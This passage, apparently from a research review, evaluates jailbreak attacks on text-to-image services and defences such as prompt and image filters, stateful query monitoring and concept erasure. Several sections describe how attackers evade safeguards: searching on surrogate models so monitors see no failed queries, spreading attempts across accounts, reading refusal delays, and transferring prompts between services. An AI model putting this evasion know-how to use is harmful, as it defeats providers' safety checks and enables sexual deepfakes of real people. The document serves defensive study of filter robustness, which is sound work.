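| *TYPO* | Qwen-Image-2 | 10% | 27% | 93% |
| *TYPO* | Seedream 5.0 Lite | 29% | 34% | 91% |

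SneakyPrompt was barely better than plain requests in the first test, where its lead on GPT Image 1.5 was three requests out of 50. On a second set of 100 requests, it did slightly worse than plain requests on the same model (20% against 21%). It did better in the second test, but on another set of requests it again fell behind plain requests on Seedream (29% against 34%).

This is a poor test of whether SneakyPrompt still works for its original purpose. SneakyPrompt replaces individual words and uses a reward that measures whether a picture resembles the request, neither of which helps much when the goal is a page of readable text. The low rates are evidence that an attack designed for one kind of content doesn't carry over to another, which matters to anyone who uses old attacks to certify a new service.

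The choice of judge also affected the results for plain requests. Nano Banana Pro produced harmful text for 26% of plain AdvBench requests in one test and 12% in the other. In the first, GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and it agreed with three human volunteers 92.5% of the time. In the second, GPT-5 scored each picture from 0 to 5 for severity and usability, and only a score of 4 or higher counted as a success. The two tests also used different sets of requests, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

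Neither of the new attacks trains a policy. In the *TYPO* attack, a language model writes prompts from a fixed list of strategies, and an evolutionary search picks which strategies to combine. *TYPO* compares this search with simpler ones on GPT-Image-2.

| Search method | Success rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 62% | – |
| Random search | 89% | 7.34 |
| Genetic algorithm | 91% | 5.58 |
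| Full method | 95% | 3.12 |

The list of strategies and the language model accounted for most of the success, reaching 62% with no search. Trying combinations at random added 27 points, and a guided search added another 6. If the test used 100 requests, as the whole-number percentages suggest, those 6 points could be chance. The guided search also cut the number of rounds by more than half, which matters where each query costs money or risks a ban. The full method needed only 2.61 queries to GPT-Image-2 per request and cost less than four cents.

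Prompts found on one of the four models succeeded on another 57% to 83% of the time with no further search. An attacker could therefore search on the service least likely to detect the attempts and use the results elsewhere.

GPT-Image-2 refused every plain request or made it harmless, but the same requests led to harmful text 95% of the time once an attacker could adapt. OpenAI's own rate of 1.09% on fixed prompts may likewise understate what an attacker who searches for working prompts could achieve, although that test used a newer model and mostly different kinds of content. OpenAI has released newer image models since these tests and may have fixed this weakness.

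### How well people do without learning

An attacker may not need a program. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five simple ways of wording a request that require no training, search or technical skill. They used the public interfaces of Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen with the default safety settings.

| Service | Least successful wording | Most successful wording |
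|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50.00% | 71.33% |
| Sora | 49.33% | 74.00% |
| Grok | 54.00% | 73.67% |
| Qwen | 51.33% | 69.33% |

These rates are in the same range as Reason2Attack's 64% to 68% and GenBreak's 30% to 80%. A high success rate on a commercial service is therefore not evidence that an attack needed reinforcement learning. To show that, a team would have to compare the attack with people given the same requests, service and number of tries.

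Mustafa and colleagues don't quite provide that comparison either. They tested different services from the other studies and chose prompts to suit each type of wording, while a learned attack has to work on whatever requests it receives. They also don't report how often plain requests succeeded on the four services. Half of the plain requests in Reason2Attack's test on Midjourney succeeded, so some of the successes here may be pictures that the services would have produced from a plain request. Others may be pictures that the companies allow, since the team judged success with existing safety checkers and its own inspection, not by each company's rules.

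The figures also have smaller problems. The team made 150 attempts with each wording on each service, but four of the twenty rates (59.67%, 62.33%, 63.00% and 73.67%) don't correspond to a whole number of attempts out of 150. The headline rate of 74.47% comes from an open model, not from any of the four services.

The tests on that open model, an early version of Stable Diffusion, give a fairer comparison because all the methods were run against the same three filters. With four pictures per prompt, the best automated method averaged 86.56%, the best simple wording written by a person 71.50%, and SneakyPrompt, which is also automated, 37.89%. With one picture, the figures were 65.84%, 51.58% and 20.22%. The best automated method beat the human wording by about 15 points in both cases, while SneakyPrompt scored more than 30 points below that wording.

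Picking the best of five wordings after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well the manual approach works. Averaged over the three filters, the other four wordings score between 46% and 54%, higher than the averages in the paper but well below 71.50%. All of them beat SneakyPrompt. The main practical advantage of a learned attack may therefore be scale, since a person has to think about each request.

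### Recorded misuse

The largest recent case of misuse involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, the company opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. Within weeks, users were undressing real people in photographs with it. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes users starting from ordinary photos posted online.

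Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that a picture and a few words were enough, so the method required almost no skill. She cites a campaign group's estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexual deepfakes, and it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In June, an investigation found such images still on the platform (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In July, the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). An EU ban on tools for undressing people in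 pictures took effect in early December, while the European Commission was still investigating Grok.

Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press that Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on November 23. The two sides disagree about whether anyone had to bypass a safeguard. Virginia claims the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a mode designed to produce nudity. The company behind Grok blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says it promptly tightened its protections.

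None of these accounts describes an attacker who used reinforcement learning, or any other automated search, to find prompts. If Virginia's account is right, nobody had a reason to, because people could get forbidden pictures just by asking for them.

These records don't mention learned attackers, but that is only weak evidence that none exist. The accounts all concern one company, and they describe the pictures and the victims more than how users arrived at their prompts. A user could also copy a prompt that someone else's program had found, and the request would look like any other. The company's logs might show signs of an automated search, such as long runs of similar refused requests from one account, but the logs aren't public.

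Users in the Grok case uploaded a photograph of a particular person and asked for a change, a kind of request that the experiments on commercial services mostly leave out. SneakyPrompt, Reason2Attack, GenBreak and JANUS all start from text alone, and their judges check whether a picture is sexual or violent, not whether it shows a real person who never agreed to it. A service could do well on those tests and still permit the misuse that led to the lawsuits.

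## Tests of filters and query monitoring as defences

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues suggested four defences against their own attack. A service could check each word of a prompt separately, reject words that aren't in a dictionary, train its filter on adversarial prompts, or remove forbidden concepts from the generator. The first three leave the generator unchanged, as do checks on the finished image and limits on repeated requests. Each of these five defences interferes with a different part of the attacker's learning.

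| Defence | How it works | Effect on a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Refuses prompts that contain listed words | A few actions always fail, and the attacker soon avoids them |
| Dictionary check | Refuses meaningless words | Fewer actions to choose from |
| Prompt classifier | Scores the meaning of the whole prompt | Prompts close to the request fail, so rewards become sparser |
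| Prompt rewriting | Changes the prompt before generation | The picture depends less on the attacker's wording |
| Image classifier | Scores the finished picture | Pictures that match the goal are the likeliest to fail |
| Joint text-and-image check | Compares the picture with written concepts | Much the same as an image classifier |
| Query limit or monitoring | Stops accounts that send too many or too similar requests | Learning may end before the policy improves |
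| Withheld feedback | Hides whether or why an attempt failed | The reward becomes harder to compute |

### Keyword lists and dictionary checks

A keyword list can block most risky prompts in a benchmark and still be vulnerable to attack. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) is a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from pornography to company logos. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 79.0% of the prompts produced the risky content with no filter, and a keyword list cut this to 11.9%. The team wrote the list specifically for the benchmark's categories, so it would probably do worse on other prompts. MMA-Diffusion, an attack that uses gradients to build made-up words, still produced many forbidden images with the list in place.

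Those made-up words did badly against a text classifier because they still had the forbidden meaning. A dictionary check should stop them too, but when Yang and colleagues limited SneakyPrompt to common English words, its bypass rate against their text classifier fell by only about five percentage points.

Language models weaken the dictionary check further because they write fluent sentences. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, attacks written by language models did best against the text classifier, especially an attack that describes forbidden content through metaphors. Prompts from Liu and colleagues' AutoPrompt are also readable enough to pass a check for meaningless text. Such a check works mainly against older attacks, and it can also reject prompts that contain harmless names, misspellings or foreign words.

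### Prompt classifiers and replayed attacks

Newer guards examine the numbers a text encoder produces, so they can respond to meaning as well as wording. *Latent Guard* (2024) looks for blocked concepts in these numbers, and the provider can change the list of concepts without retraining the guard. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), GuardT2I turns the encoded prompt back into an ordinary sentence, then applies a blacklist and a classifier.

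*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the encoder's attention heads, small units that each extract different information from the prompt. For each head, it finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and it then measures how far a new prompt lies along all these directions. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small classifier on the encoding of the marker that ends the prompt, because this encoding summarises the whole text.

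Both teams tested several guards on prompts that SneakyPrompt had already produced and on harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The times come from the AEIOU tests, and those for the three commercial guards (OpenAI, Azure and AWS) probably include internet delays.

| Guard | Attack prompts missed, AEIOU tests | Attack prompts missed, SafeGuider tests | Harmless captions refused, AEIOU tests | Harmless captions refused, SafeGuider tests | Time per prompt |
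|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.9% | 33.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1,288 ms |
| Azure | 19.4% | 19.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 923 ms |
| AWS Comprehend | 23.0% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 286 ms |
| Open text classifier | 9.7% | 6.7% | 35.3% | 35.1% | 9 ms |
| Latent Guard | 75.7% | – | 14.0% | – | 168 ms |
| GuardT2I | 11.7% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 47.7% | 352 ms |
| AEIOU | 1.0% | – | 0.9% | – | 0.6 ms |
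| SafeGuider | – | 2.8% | – | 0.2% | – |

The guards' miss rates on attack prompts were mostly similar in the two sets of tests. However, GuardT2I refused 7.8% of harmless captions in one set and 47.7% in the other. The threshold was probably different, since GuardT2I also missed fewer attacks in the set where it refused more captions. A provider can lower almost any guard's miss rate by refusing more honest users, so the miss rate and the rate of harmless captions refused are not very informative separately.

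The reported false-refusal rates for the new guards may also be too low. Wang, Chen and colleagues removed every caption containing a sensitive word, which leaves out the harmless prompts a filter is most likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues give examples of such prompts, including one about bridesmaid dresses in nude tones and one about training medical students to treat gunshot wounds. They included similar prompts in their data, and SafeGuider's classifier wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless captions from the same source as its training data.

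All the attack prompts in the table came from earlier searches, so these tests show how well a guard recognises old attacks. *PromptGuard* (2025), which adds a trained safety signal to the prompt, also allowed almost no unsafe images from SneakyPrompt's made-up words. An attacker who faces a new guard would run the search again against it.

### Attacks that adapt to the filter

Wang, Chen and colleagues reran SneakyPrompt with the AEIOU defence in place, and the attack never succeeded. When the model checked only for sensitive words, the attack succeeded on 46% of 100 requests according to human judges and 48% according to a classifier.

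The AEIOU experiments are good evidence that the defence works against SneakyPrompt, although zero successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. They are much weaker evidence that it works against newer learned attacks. SneakyPrompt replaces only a few words, so the rest of the prompt still suggests the forbidden meaning. A trained language model can rewrite the whole prompt, and the experiments don't include an attacker of that kind.

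The team also tested AEIOU against a stronger attacker that had a copy of the text encoder, full knowledge of AEIOU, and used MMA-Diffusion's gradients instead of reinforcement learning. This attacker succeeded on 75% to 79% of requests without AEIOU and 28% to 31% with it. Attacking AEIOU also raised the memory required from under 10 gigabytes to nearly 50.

The team then trained AEIOU adversarially, adding just 25 successful attack prompts to its training data and giving them extra weight. This lowered the rate to between 6% and 7%. Adversarial examples had made little difference against replayed SneakyPrompt prompts. AEIOU missed about 2% of those when trained without adversarial examples and 1% when trained with them. Such examples seem to matter more against an attacker who targets the filter.

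However, the paper doesn't state whether the attacker optimised new prompts against the retrained filter. If the team only replayed the old prompts, the drop shows that AEIOU learned to recognise them and similar ones. Even a test with new prompts would cover only one round of retraining, and both the attacker and the filter can be retrained again.

SafeGuider appears to do better against an attacker with full knowledge. On a set of prompts for sexual images, the attack success rate fell from 87.22% without SafeGuider to at most 1.84% with it. The percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, so 1.84% would be four prompts. When the attacker aimed only to get past SafeGuider, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced nudity. The attacker faces the same conflict as in the cat example, because changing a prompt to get past the filter can also remove the content the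 attacker wants.

But the two teams built their attacks differently, which could explain much of the gap between 1.84% and 31%. SafeGuider's attacker minimised a weighted sum of a content loss and an evasion loss, which keeps rewarding a prompt for looking safer even after it has passed the filter. If the filter blocks scores above 0.5, prompts that score 0.49 and 0.10 both pass, but the first probably keeps more of the forbidden meaning. AEIOU's attacker switched to optimising content once the prompt was just inside the limit. Running the same attack on both guards would give a fairer comparison.

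### Checks on the finished picture

An image filter examines the picture the attacker wants, so rewording the prompt helps only if it changes that picture. SneakyPrompt needed an average of 17.18 queries to get past an ordinary image classifier, far more than for a keyword list, and 22.28 for a classifier built on CLIP. Yang and colleagues conclude that filters resist better when they use both text and image information. Both classifiers slowed the attack, but SneakyPrompt eventually bypassed them every time.

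Image filters also tend to work better on some kinds of content than others. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, one filter reduced the share of prompts that yielded explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2%, but reduced the share for weapons and conflict only from 84.6% to 81.6%. Another, Q16, reduced weapons and conflict to 36.5% but left pornography at 83.4%. Both filters act after the provider has used the computation needed to generate the picture.

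*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) checks the image late in the denoising process, once its contents are visible. If the checker finds a forbidden region, another model generates five repairs, and the system keeps one only if it looks safer and still fits the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered SneakyPrompt's success rate from 7.00% to 1.79%. On FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, the rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%.

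A harmless picture requires one extra check at each inspected step, and a flagged one also requires the repairs. In separate tests, the checker missed 22% of nude images and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones. A false alarm does less harm than it would with an ordinary filter because the user still receives a picture.

### Two filters that each miss 10%

Providers often combine filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 rewordings of a request for a cat, and each of two filters misses 100 of them. If the errors are independent, both filters miss 10 rewordings, or 1%. If half of the rewordings that fool the first filter also fool the second, both miss 50, or 5%. If the two filters miss the same 100, the second adds no protection.

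Real filters miss many of the same prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* combined the keyword list, a text classifier and the two image filters. Used alone, they left 11.9%, 24.7%, 66.2% and 51.0% of prompts producing risky images, respectively. (The paper gives an average of 17.0% for the text classifier, but its results for the 14 categories average 24.7%.) If the filters' errors were independent within each category, only about 2% of prompts would have got past all four, but 8.9% did.

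For cartoon characters, 3.0% of prompts got past the keyword list, and the other three filters caught none of these, probably because they weren't designed to recognise copyrighted characters. For explicit pornography, 2.1% got past the list and 1.3% past the text classifier, but none got past the combination. The filters missed some of the same prompts even though these were ordinary risky prompts that no attacker had tailored to evade them.

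In the example, an attacker who picks rewordings at random succeeds 1% of the time, but one that learns can search for the prompts that both filters miss. If the reward requires passing both filters, only those 10 prompts earn it, so training moves the policy towards them even when the filters' errors are independent. GenBreak trained against two text filters and an image filter at once, and 60.8% of its nudity prompts succeeded.

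The second filter mainly delays the attacker's first reward. If one filter misses 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If two independent filters each miss 10%, this rises to 92%, so the attacker depends more on partial credit. Layering therefore works best when the attacker can't make many attempts and can't tell which filter stopped each one.

### What a search looks like to the provider

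A provider sees a SneakyPrompt search as a series of nearly identical requests, each with a few words changed. The service refuses many of the early versions, and the series ends when one passes.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such series in attacks on image classifiers. "Stateful" means that the defence remembers earlier queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes the basic rule. The service stores the last $k$ queries and flags a new query $x_t$ if its average distance from them falls below a threshold $\tau$:

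$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x_t, x_{t-j}) < \tau$$

The detector can't start until it has stored $k$ queries. Attacks on image classifiers often need hundreds of queries, but SneakyPrompt averaged about 15 on Stable Diffusion. If $k$ is 50, a typical search ends before the detector starts. If $k$ is 10, the detector could catch that search, but it might also flag an honest user who tries a dozen versions of a picture to get the lighting right.

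*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar queries won't stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts, and explains why text is harder to monitor than images. An attacker can reword a query freely, so the detector has to compare meanings. Honest users of language models also send many similar requests, so the detector must judge whether a group of requests is harmful. Because an attacker can use many accounts, the provider has to compare requests across all its users.

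False alarms are a serious problem when attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a monitor catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Suspending every flagged account would then punish more than 100 honest users for each attacker caught, so a provider would need a second check or a milder response, such as slowing flagged accounts down.

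A simpler defence is to limit how many refused requests each account can make. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about a 40% chance of at least one success. If a stricter filter lowers the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance over ten attempts falls to about 10%. The same limit thus protects more when the filter is stricter. However, the attacker can get more attempts by opening more accounts.

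Such a limit also requires few false refusals. At AEIOU's false-refusal rate of 0.85%, an honest user would reach ten refusals after about 1,200 prompts on average, compared with about 21 prompts at the 47.7% rate that Qi and colleagues measured for GuardT2I.

An attacker can avoid query monitoring by training on a surrogate model. The thousands of failed attempts stay on the attacker's own computer, and the provider receives only the finished prompts. Reason2Attack and GenBreak both worked this way in their tests on commercial services. Yang and colleagues point out that reusing a successful prompt also avoids repeated queries, which makes detection less likely. If an account sends only one fluent request, a monitor has no other queries to compare it with, though a provider might notice the same prompt arriving from many accounts.

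### Withholding or blurring feedback

A provider could instead make each attempt less informative. A refusal shows the attacker that the filter caught the prompt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that this signal lets attackers map the filter's boundary. Their system therefore always returns a picture but blurs the forbidden parts.

If a prompt looks unsafe, the system generates the picture privately and encodes it. It then disturbs one patch of the latent code at a time and measures how much each change reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful concept. It blurs the areas of the picture that correspond to the patches with the largest effect. On prompts from SneakyPrompt, this removed 99.5% of detected nudity when the prompts used natural words and 98.4% when they used made-up words. Stable Diffusion's usual filter removed 71.2% and 71.4%, respectively.

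These tests used fixed prompts, so they measure how well the system blurs but don't show whether blurring instead of refusing slows a learner down. Blurring might even help the learner. Suppose four attempts to get a cat all fail. If the service refuses each one and the attacker rewards only successful attempts, the rewards are all 0 and the learner gets no signal. If the service returns blurred pictures with similarity scores of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, the learner will favour the fourth prompt. This helps the attacker only if a less blurred picture means that the prompt is closer to passing. An attacker could also train a program to recognise the blur, which would restore the yes-or-no signal.

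Prompt rewriting also avoids refusals. When SafeGuider finds a prompt unsafe, it removes words until the rest looks safe but keeps much of the original meaning. A blocked request for a cat on a red chair might become a request for a red chair. SafeGuider removed 88.52% of the nudity from SneakyPrompt's images. In a speed test where generation took 65 seconds, it added about 12 seconds per prompt on average. *DiSCO* (2026) adds words to the end of every prompt, which reduced the success of four other attacks by a relative 37.3% on average. It also reduced the similarity between harmless pictures and their captions by 4.7%.

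Response time could reveal which filter blocked a request, even when every refusal has the same wording. A prompt filter can refuse immediately, while an image filter has to wait for the picture. An attacker could therefore use the delay to give partial credit to prompts that pass the prompt filter, which identical refusals from layered filters would otherwise prevent. A provider could delay all refusals equally, but honest users would then wait longer to learn that they need to rephrase.

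Honest users benefit from knowing why a service refused their request. AEIOU can highlight the words that triggered a refusal. In a test of 100 harmful prompts, removing the highlighted words cut the number of forbidden images from 87 to 5, so the highlights usually identified the right words. But SneakyPrompt's first step is to find those same words, and an explanation would give them to the attacker. One compromise would be to explain only an account's first few refusals. This would help someone who made a careless request but give little help to an attacker who needs dozens of attempts.

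## Tests of defences inside the generator

Filters leave the generator able to produce the content they block. Other defences work inside the generator, either by changing its parameters in advance or by correcting each image as it forms.

### Cutting the link between a word and an image

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. To erase cats, for example, a method called ESD fine-tunes the model until the word "cat" has little more effect than an empty prompt. UCE calculates a one-off edit to the layers that connect text to image regions. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder on adversarial prompts, and ConceptPrune removes the parts of the network most involved in drawing the concept.

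A model that no longer responds to the prompt "cat" may still be able to draw a cat. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tested this by erasing ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the model's images. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts when the model was prompted for them.

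| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Stand-in for the name | Image already begun | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD (text layers only) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

For the second column of figures, a program with a copy of the erased model searched for a new text encoding to replace the concept's name. For the third, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The erased model therefore started from a rough layout, so these figures probably overstate what it could draw by itself.

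UCE and ESD seem mainly to cut the link between a concept and its name, since a new "name" brought the concept back most of the time. STEREO, which alternates a search for adversarial prompts with further erasure, held up much better. So did gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. But both left the model much worse at drawing other things.

*TINA+*, the text-free test mentioned earlier, searches for starting noise from which the erased model redraws a picture of the concept with an empty prompt. Success alone is weak evidence, because such a search can make even an untrained network with random parameters redraw the picture. TINA+ therefore penalises paths on which the latent code's values shrink far below their normal size for that stage of denoising. This makes a recovered picture better evidence that the model can still draw the concept.

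### REFORGE

An attacker on a hosted service has no copy of the erased model to search. In *REFORGE*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such an attacker on a service that accepts a picture along with the prompt. The attacker prepares the picture using a surrogate model and gradients, not reinforcement learning, and can query the target ten times. The team tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 150 requests for nudity, 45 for parachutes and 48 for the style of Van Gogh. Each cell gives the success rate for plain prompts, then for REFORGE.

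| Erasure method | Nudity | Parachute | Van Gogh style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.0% → 65.3% | 15.6% → 93.3% | 58.3% → 64.6% |
| UCE | 54.7% → 69.3% | 6.7% → 71.1% | 100% → 97.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.7% → 62.7% | 4.4% → 57.8% | 14.6% → 20.8% |
| DoCo | 76.0% → 89.3% | 46.7% → 91.1% | 70.8% → 83.3% |
| MACE | 24.0% → 14.7% | 6.7% → 11.1% | 83.3% → 83.3% |
| ConceptPrune | 94.7% → 98.0% | 95.6% → 97.8% | 100% → 100% |
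| Average | 47.7% → 66.6% | 29.3% → 70.4% | 71.2% → 75.0% |

Many of these successes needed no attack. Plain prompts produced the Van Gogh style 71.2% of the time, so REFORGE could add little. Its most striking result is against AdvUnlearn, where it raised the nudity rate from 4.7% to 62.7%. AdvUnlearn was trained to resist adversarial text, but REFORGE attacks through the image. MACE mostly resisted the attack for nudity and parachutes, but it failed on the Van Gogh style even with plain prompts.

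The other attacks in this test could change only the text, so part of REFORGE's lead comes from its extra input. A REFORGE attacker also starts with a picture of the concept, so the attack is more useful for imitating a style or making new variations than for obtaining a first example.

SneakyPrompt, the only other attack tested that used reinforcement learning, never did better than plain prompts. Its success rates averaged 32.9% for nudity, 17.4% for parachutes and 35.8% for Van Gogh. An erased model has no filter to get past, so replacing words mostly weakens the request. SneakyPrompt also had only ten queries here, fewer than the 15 or so it averaged against filters.

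### Attackers that train on the erased model

AutoPrompt, described earlier, is a harder test because it trains a language model against a particular erased model. Liu and colleagues ran it against AdvUnlearn on requests for nudity that had failed as plain prompts. It succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% and 9.5% for two attacks that use gradients. For violence, it succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the better gradient attack. The low success rates of attacks AdvUnlearn was designed to resist were therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist a new one. However, adding one fixed phrase to every prompt, with no training, succeeded 19.5% of the time for nudity, so the language model explains only part of the gap.

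*ReLAPSe* trains a language model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and rewards prompts that help the erased model predict the noise in an image better than it would with no prompt. This reward needs no image detector, but the attacker must be able to read the model's noise predictions, which a hosted service doesn't return.

### Newer erasure methods

Some newer methods try to remove the ability to draw the concept as well as the link to its name. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, start with pictures of the concept and use an editing program to make a matching picture without it. To erase cats, the pair might be a cat on a red chair and the same chair empty. They add noise to the first picture and train the model to predict

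$$\epsilon^* = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent code of the cat picture, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the latent code of the empty chair, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise at that step. Removing this "noise" from the cat picture leaves the empty chair. The model learns to do this both with the prompt and with an empty one.

Most of the protection came from training with an empty prompt. When the team trained only with non-empty prompts, TINA+ recovered the Van Gogh style 66% of the time. When they trained with both, TINA+ never recovered it, but ordinary images got much worse, with an FID score of 22.0 against 14.0 for the original model. Training the model to treat the edited pictures as it had before brought the score down to 14.7.

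Across seven attacks on VisualErase, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh, 8% for pictures of Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. STEREO did about as well against most of the attacks, but TINA+ recovered the three concepts from it 46%, 94% and 47.5% of the time. Erasing Van Gogh with VisualErase took 14 minutes on one H100 chip, about half as long as with STEREO.

Several of the seven attacks use the erased model itself to search for inputs, so they adapt to it to some extent. But none was designed to beat VisualErase, and the tests didn't include REFORGE or a language model trained by reinforcement learning. VisualErase and TINA+ come from the same team, and VisualErase's training with an empty prompt targets exactly what TINA+ exploits. The Van Gogh tests used about 50 cases, so zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

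Other new methods are also tested mostly with existing attacks. *HOSE* (2026), from November, uses Ring-A-Bell and P4D, which were also used to test VisualErase. *GRACE* (2026) adds a search over text encodings and finds that this search restores concepts erased by several older methods.

Comparisons between methods are hard to trust because the rankings change from test to test. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) ranks ConceptPrune as the most robust to adversarial prompts of the methods it tested, but in the REFORGE tests ConceptPrune failed on nearly every plain prompt. After MACE was used to erase the Van Gogh style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model still produced that style for 83.3% of plain prompts in the REFORGE tests and 4.0% in the VisualErase tests. The two teams used different style classifiers and may have used different copies of the erased model.

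Findings on the drawbacks of these defences are more consistent. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some retraining methods resist attacks well but noticeably worsen unrelated images and take far more computing than quick model edits, which are less reliable.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to erase a concept from a model. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) treats denoising as a sequence of decisions, as Black and colleagues did, and scores the finished image. *ForceForget* (2026) uses reinforcement learning partly because the method needs no example of the correct output. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to concept erasure in flow-matching models and tests the results with adversarial prompts from existing attacks. Here too, the model may learn to fool the detector instead of erasing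 the concept.

### SafeRedir

SafeRedir leaves the generator's parameters alone and changes the encoded prompt while the image forms. At each denoising step, a small classifier reads the encoded prompt, the current latent code and the step number. If it predicts an unsafe image, a second network shifts the encodings of the words responsible. For a token with encoding $p$, the new encoding is

$$\hat p = p + \alpha\,\lVert p\rVert\,\frac{m\Delta}{\lVert m\Delta\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

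where $\Delta$ is the predicted shift towards a safe meaning, $\alpha$ sets its strength, $m$ is a mask between 0 and 1 that picks out the relevant tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The fraction rescales the shift to a length of about 1, so a mask value of 0.1 has almost the same effect as a value of 1. In practice, $\alpha$ must therefore do most of the work of controlling the strength.

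The networks learn from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as "a cat on a red chair" and "a cushion on a red chair". On disguised prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack, a classifier that used only the text detected the unwanted concept at 51.7% of steps, while the full version, which also used the latent code, detected it at 74.7%. One detection is enough to trigger a correction, and the full version detected the concept at least once for 99.6% of the prompts.

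Liu and colleagues report that SafeRedir removed nudity from 99.84% of images made from openly unsafe prompts. On the same MMA-Diffusion prompts, 1.73% still produced nudity with SafeRedir, compared with 1.03% with AdvUnlearn. On I2P, a set of human-written prompts that often lead to inappropriate images, the rates were 0.70% with SafeRedir and 1.88% with AdvUnlearn.

These prompts predate SafeRedir, but the team also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, a gradient attack that searches for a new prompt against each defended model. Against SafeRedir, it succeeded 9.38% of the time for nudity, 3.12% for churches and 50.16% for the Van Gogh style. SafeRedir had the lowest rate of the methods tested on Van Gogh, but half the attacks still worked, perhaps because a style affects the whole image and is harder to trace to a few words.

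Finally, the team gave the attack a second goal, fooling SafeRedir's classifier, and varied the weight on that goal from 0 to 1. The success rate for nudity ranged from 1.56% to 7.81%. A weight of 0 gives the original attack, which succeeded 9.38% of the time, so an attacker who knows about the defence should do at least that well. The difference could be chance, but an adaptive attack that does no better than the standard one is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack itself may be poor. It also targeted only the classifier, not the network that shifts the encodings.

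SafeRedir takes up 50 megabytes and adds less than 1.5% to generation time for unsafe prompts. On unsafe prompts about people, 95.6% of images made with the defence still showed a person, compared with 96.6% without it, so it rarely removes the subject along with the nudity. A version trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on six related models without retraining, but a model that encodes prompts differently would need a newly trained version.

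### A policy that corrects the image as it forms

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee train a policy to decide how strongly to correct each image. The generator stays frozen, and the policy has only about 0.8 million parameters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts at every fifth of the 50 denoising steps.

The policy needs an early warning, so the system first estimates the finished latent code from the current one, $z_t$, and the predicted noise, $\epsilon_t$:

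$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This rearranges the formula that developers use to add noise during training. A small network called the probe then gives the estimate a risk score $\hat s_t$ between 0 and 1. The probe was trained to imitate two existing image checkers, a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation service, which would be slow to run at every check.

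The policy never sees the image itself. It reads the risk score, the step number and a few summary statistics, such as the average and the spread, for each channel of the latent code and the predicted noise. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that comes to 34 numbers. A recurrent network keeps track of earlier checks. The action $a_t$ is a strength between 0 and 1, and the corrected noise prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - 3\,a_t\,d_t$$

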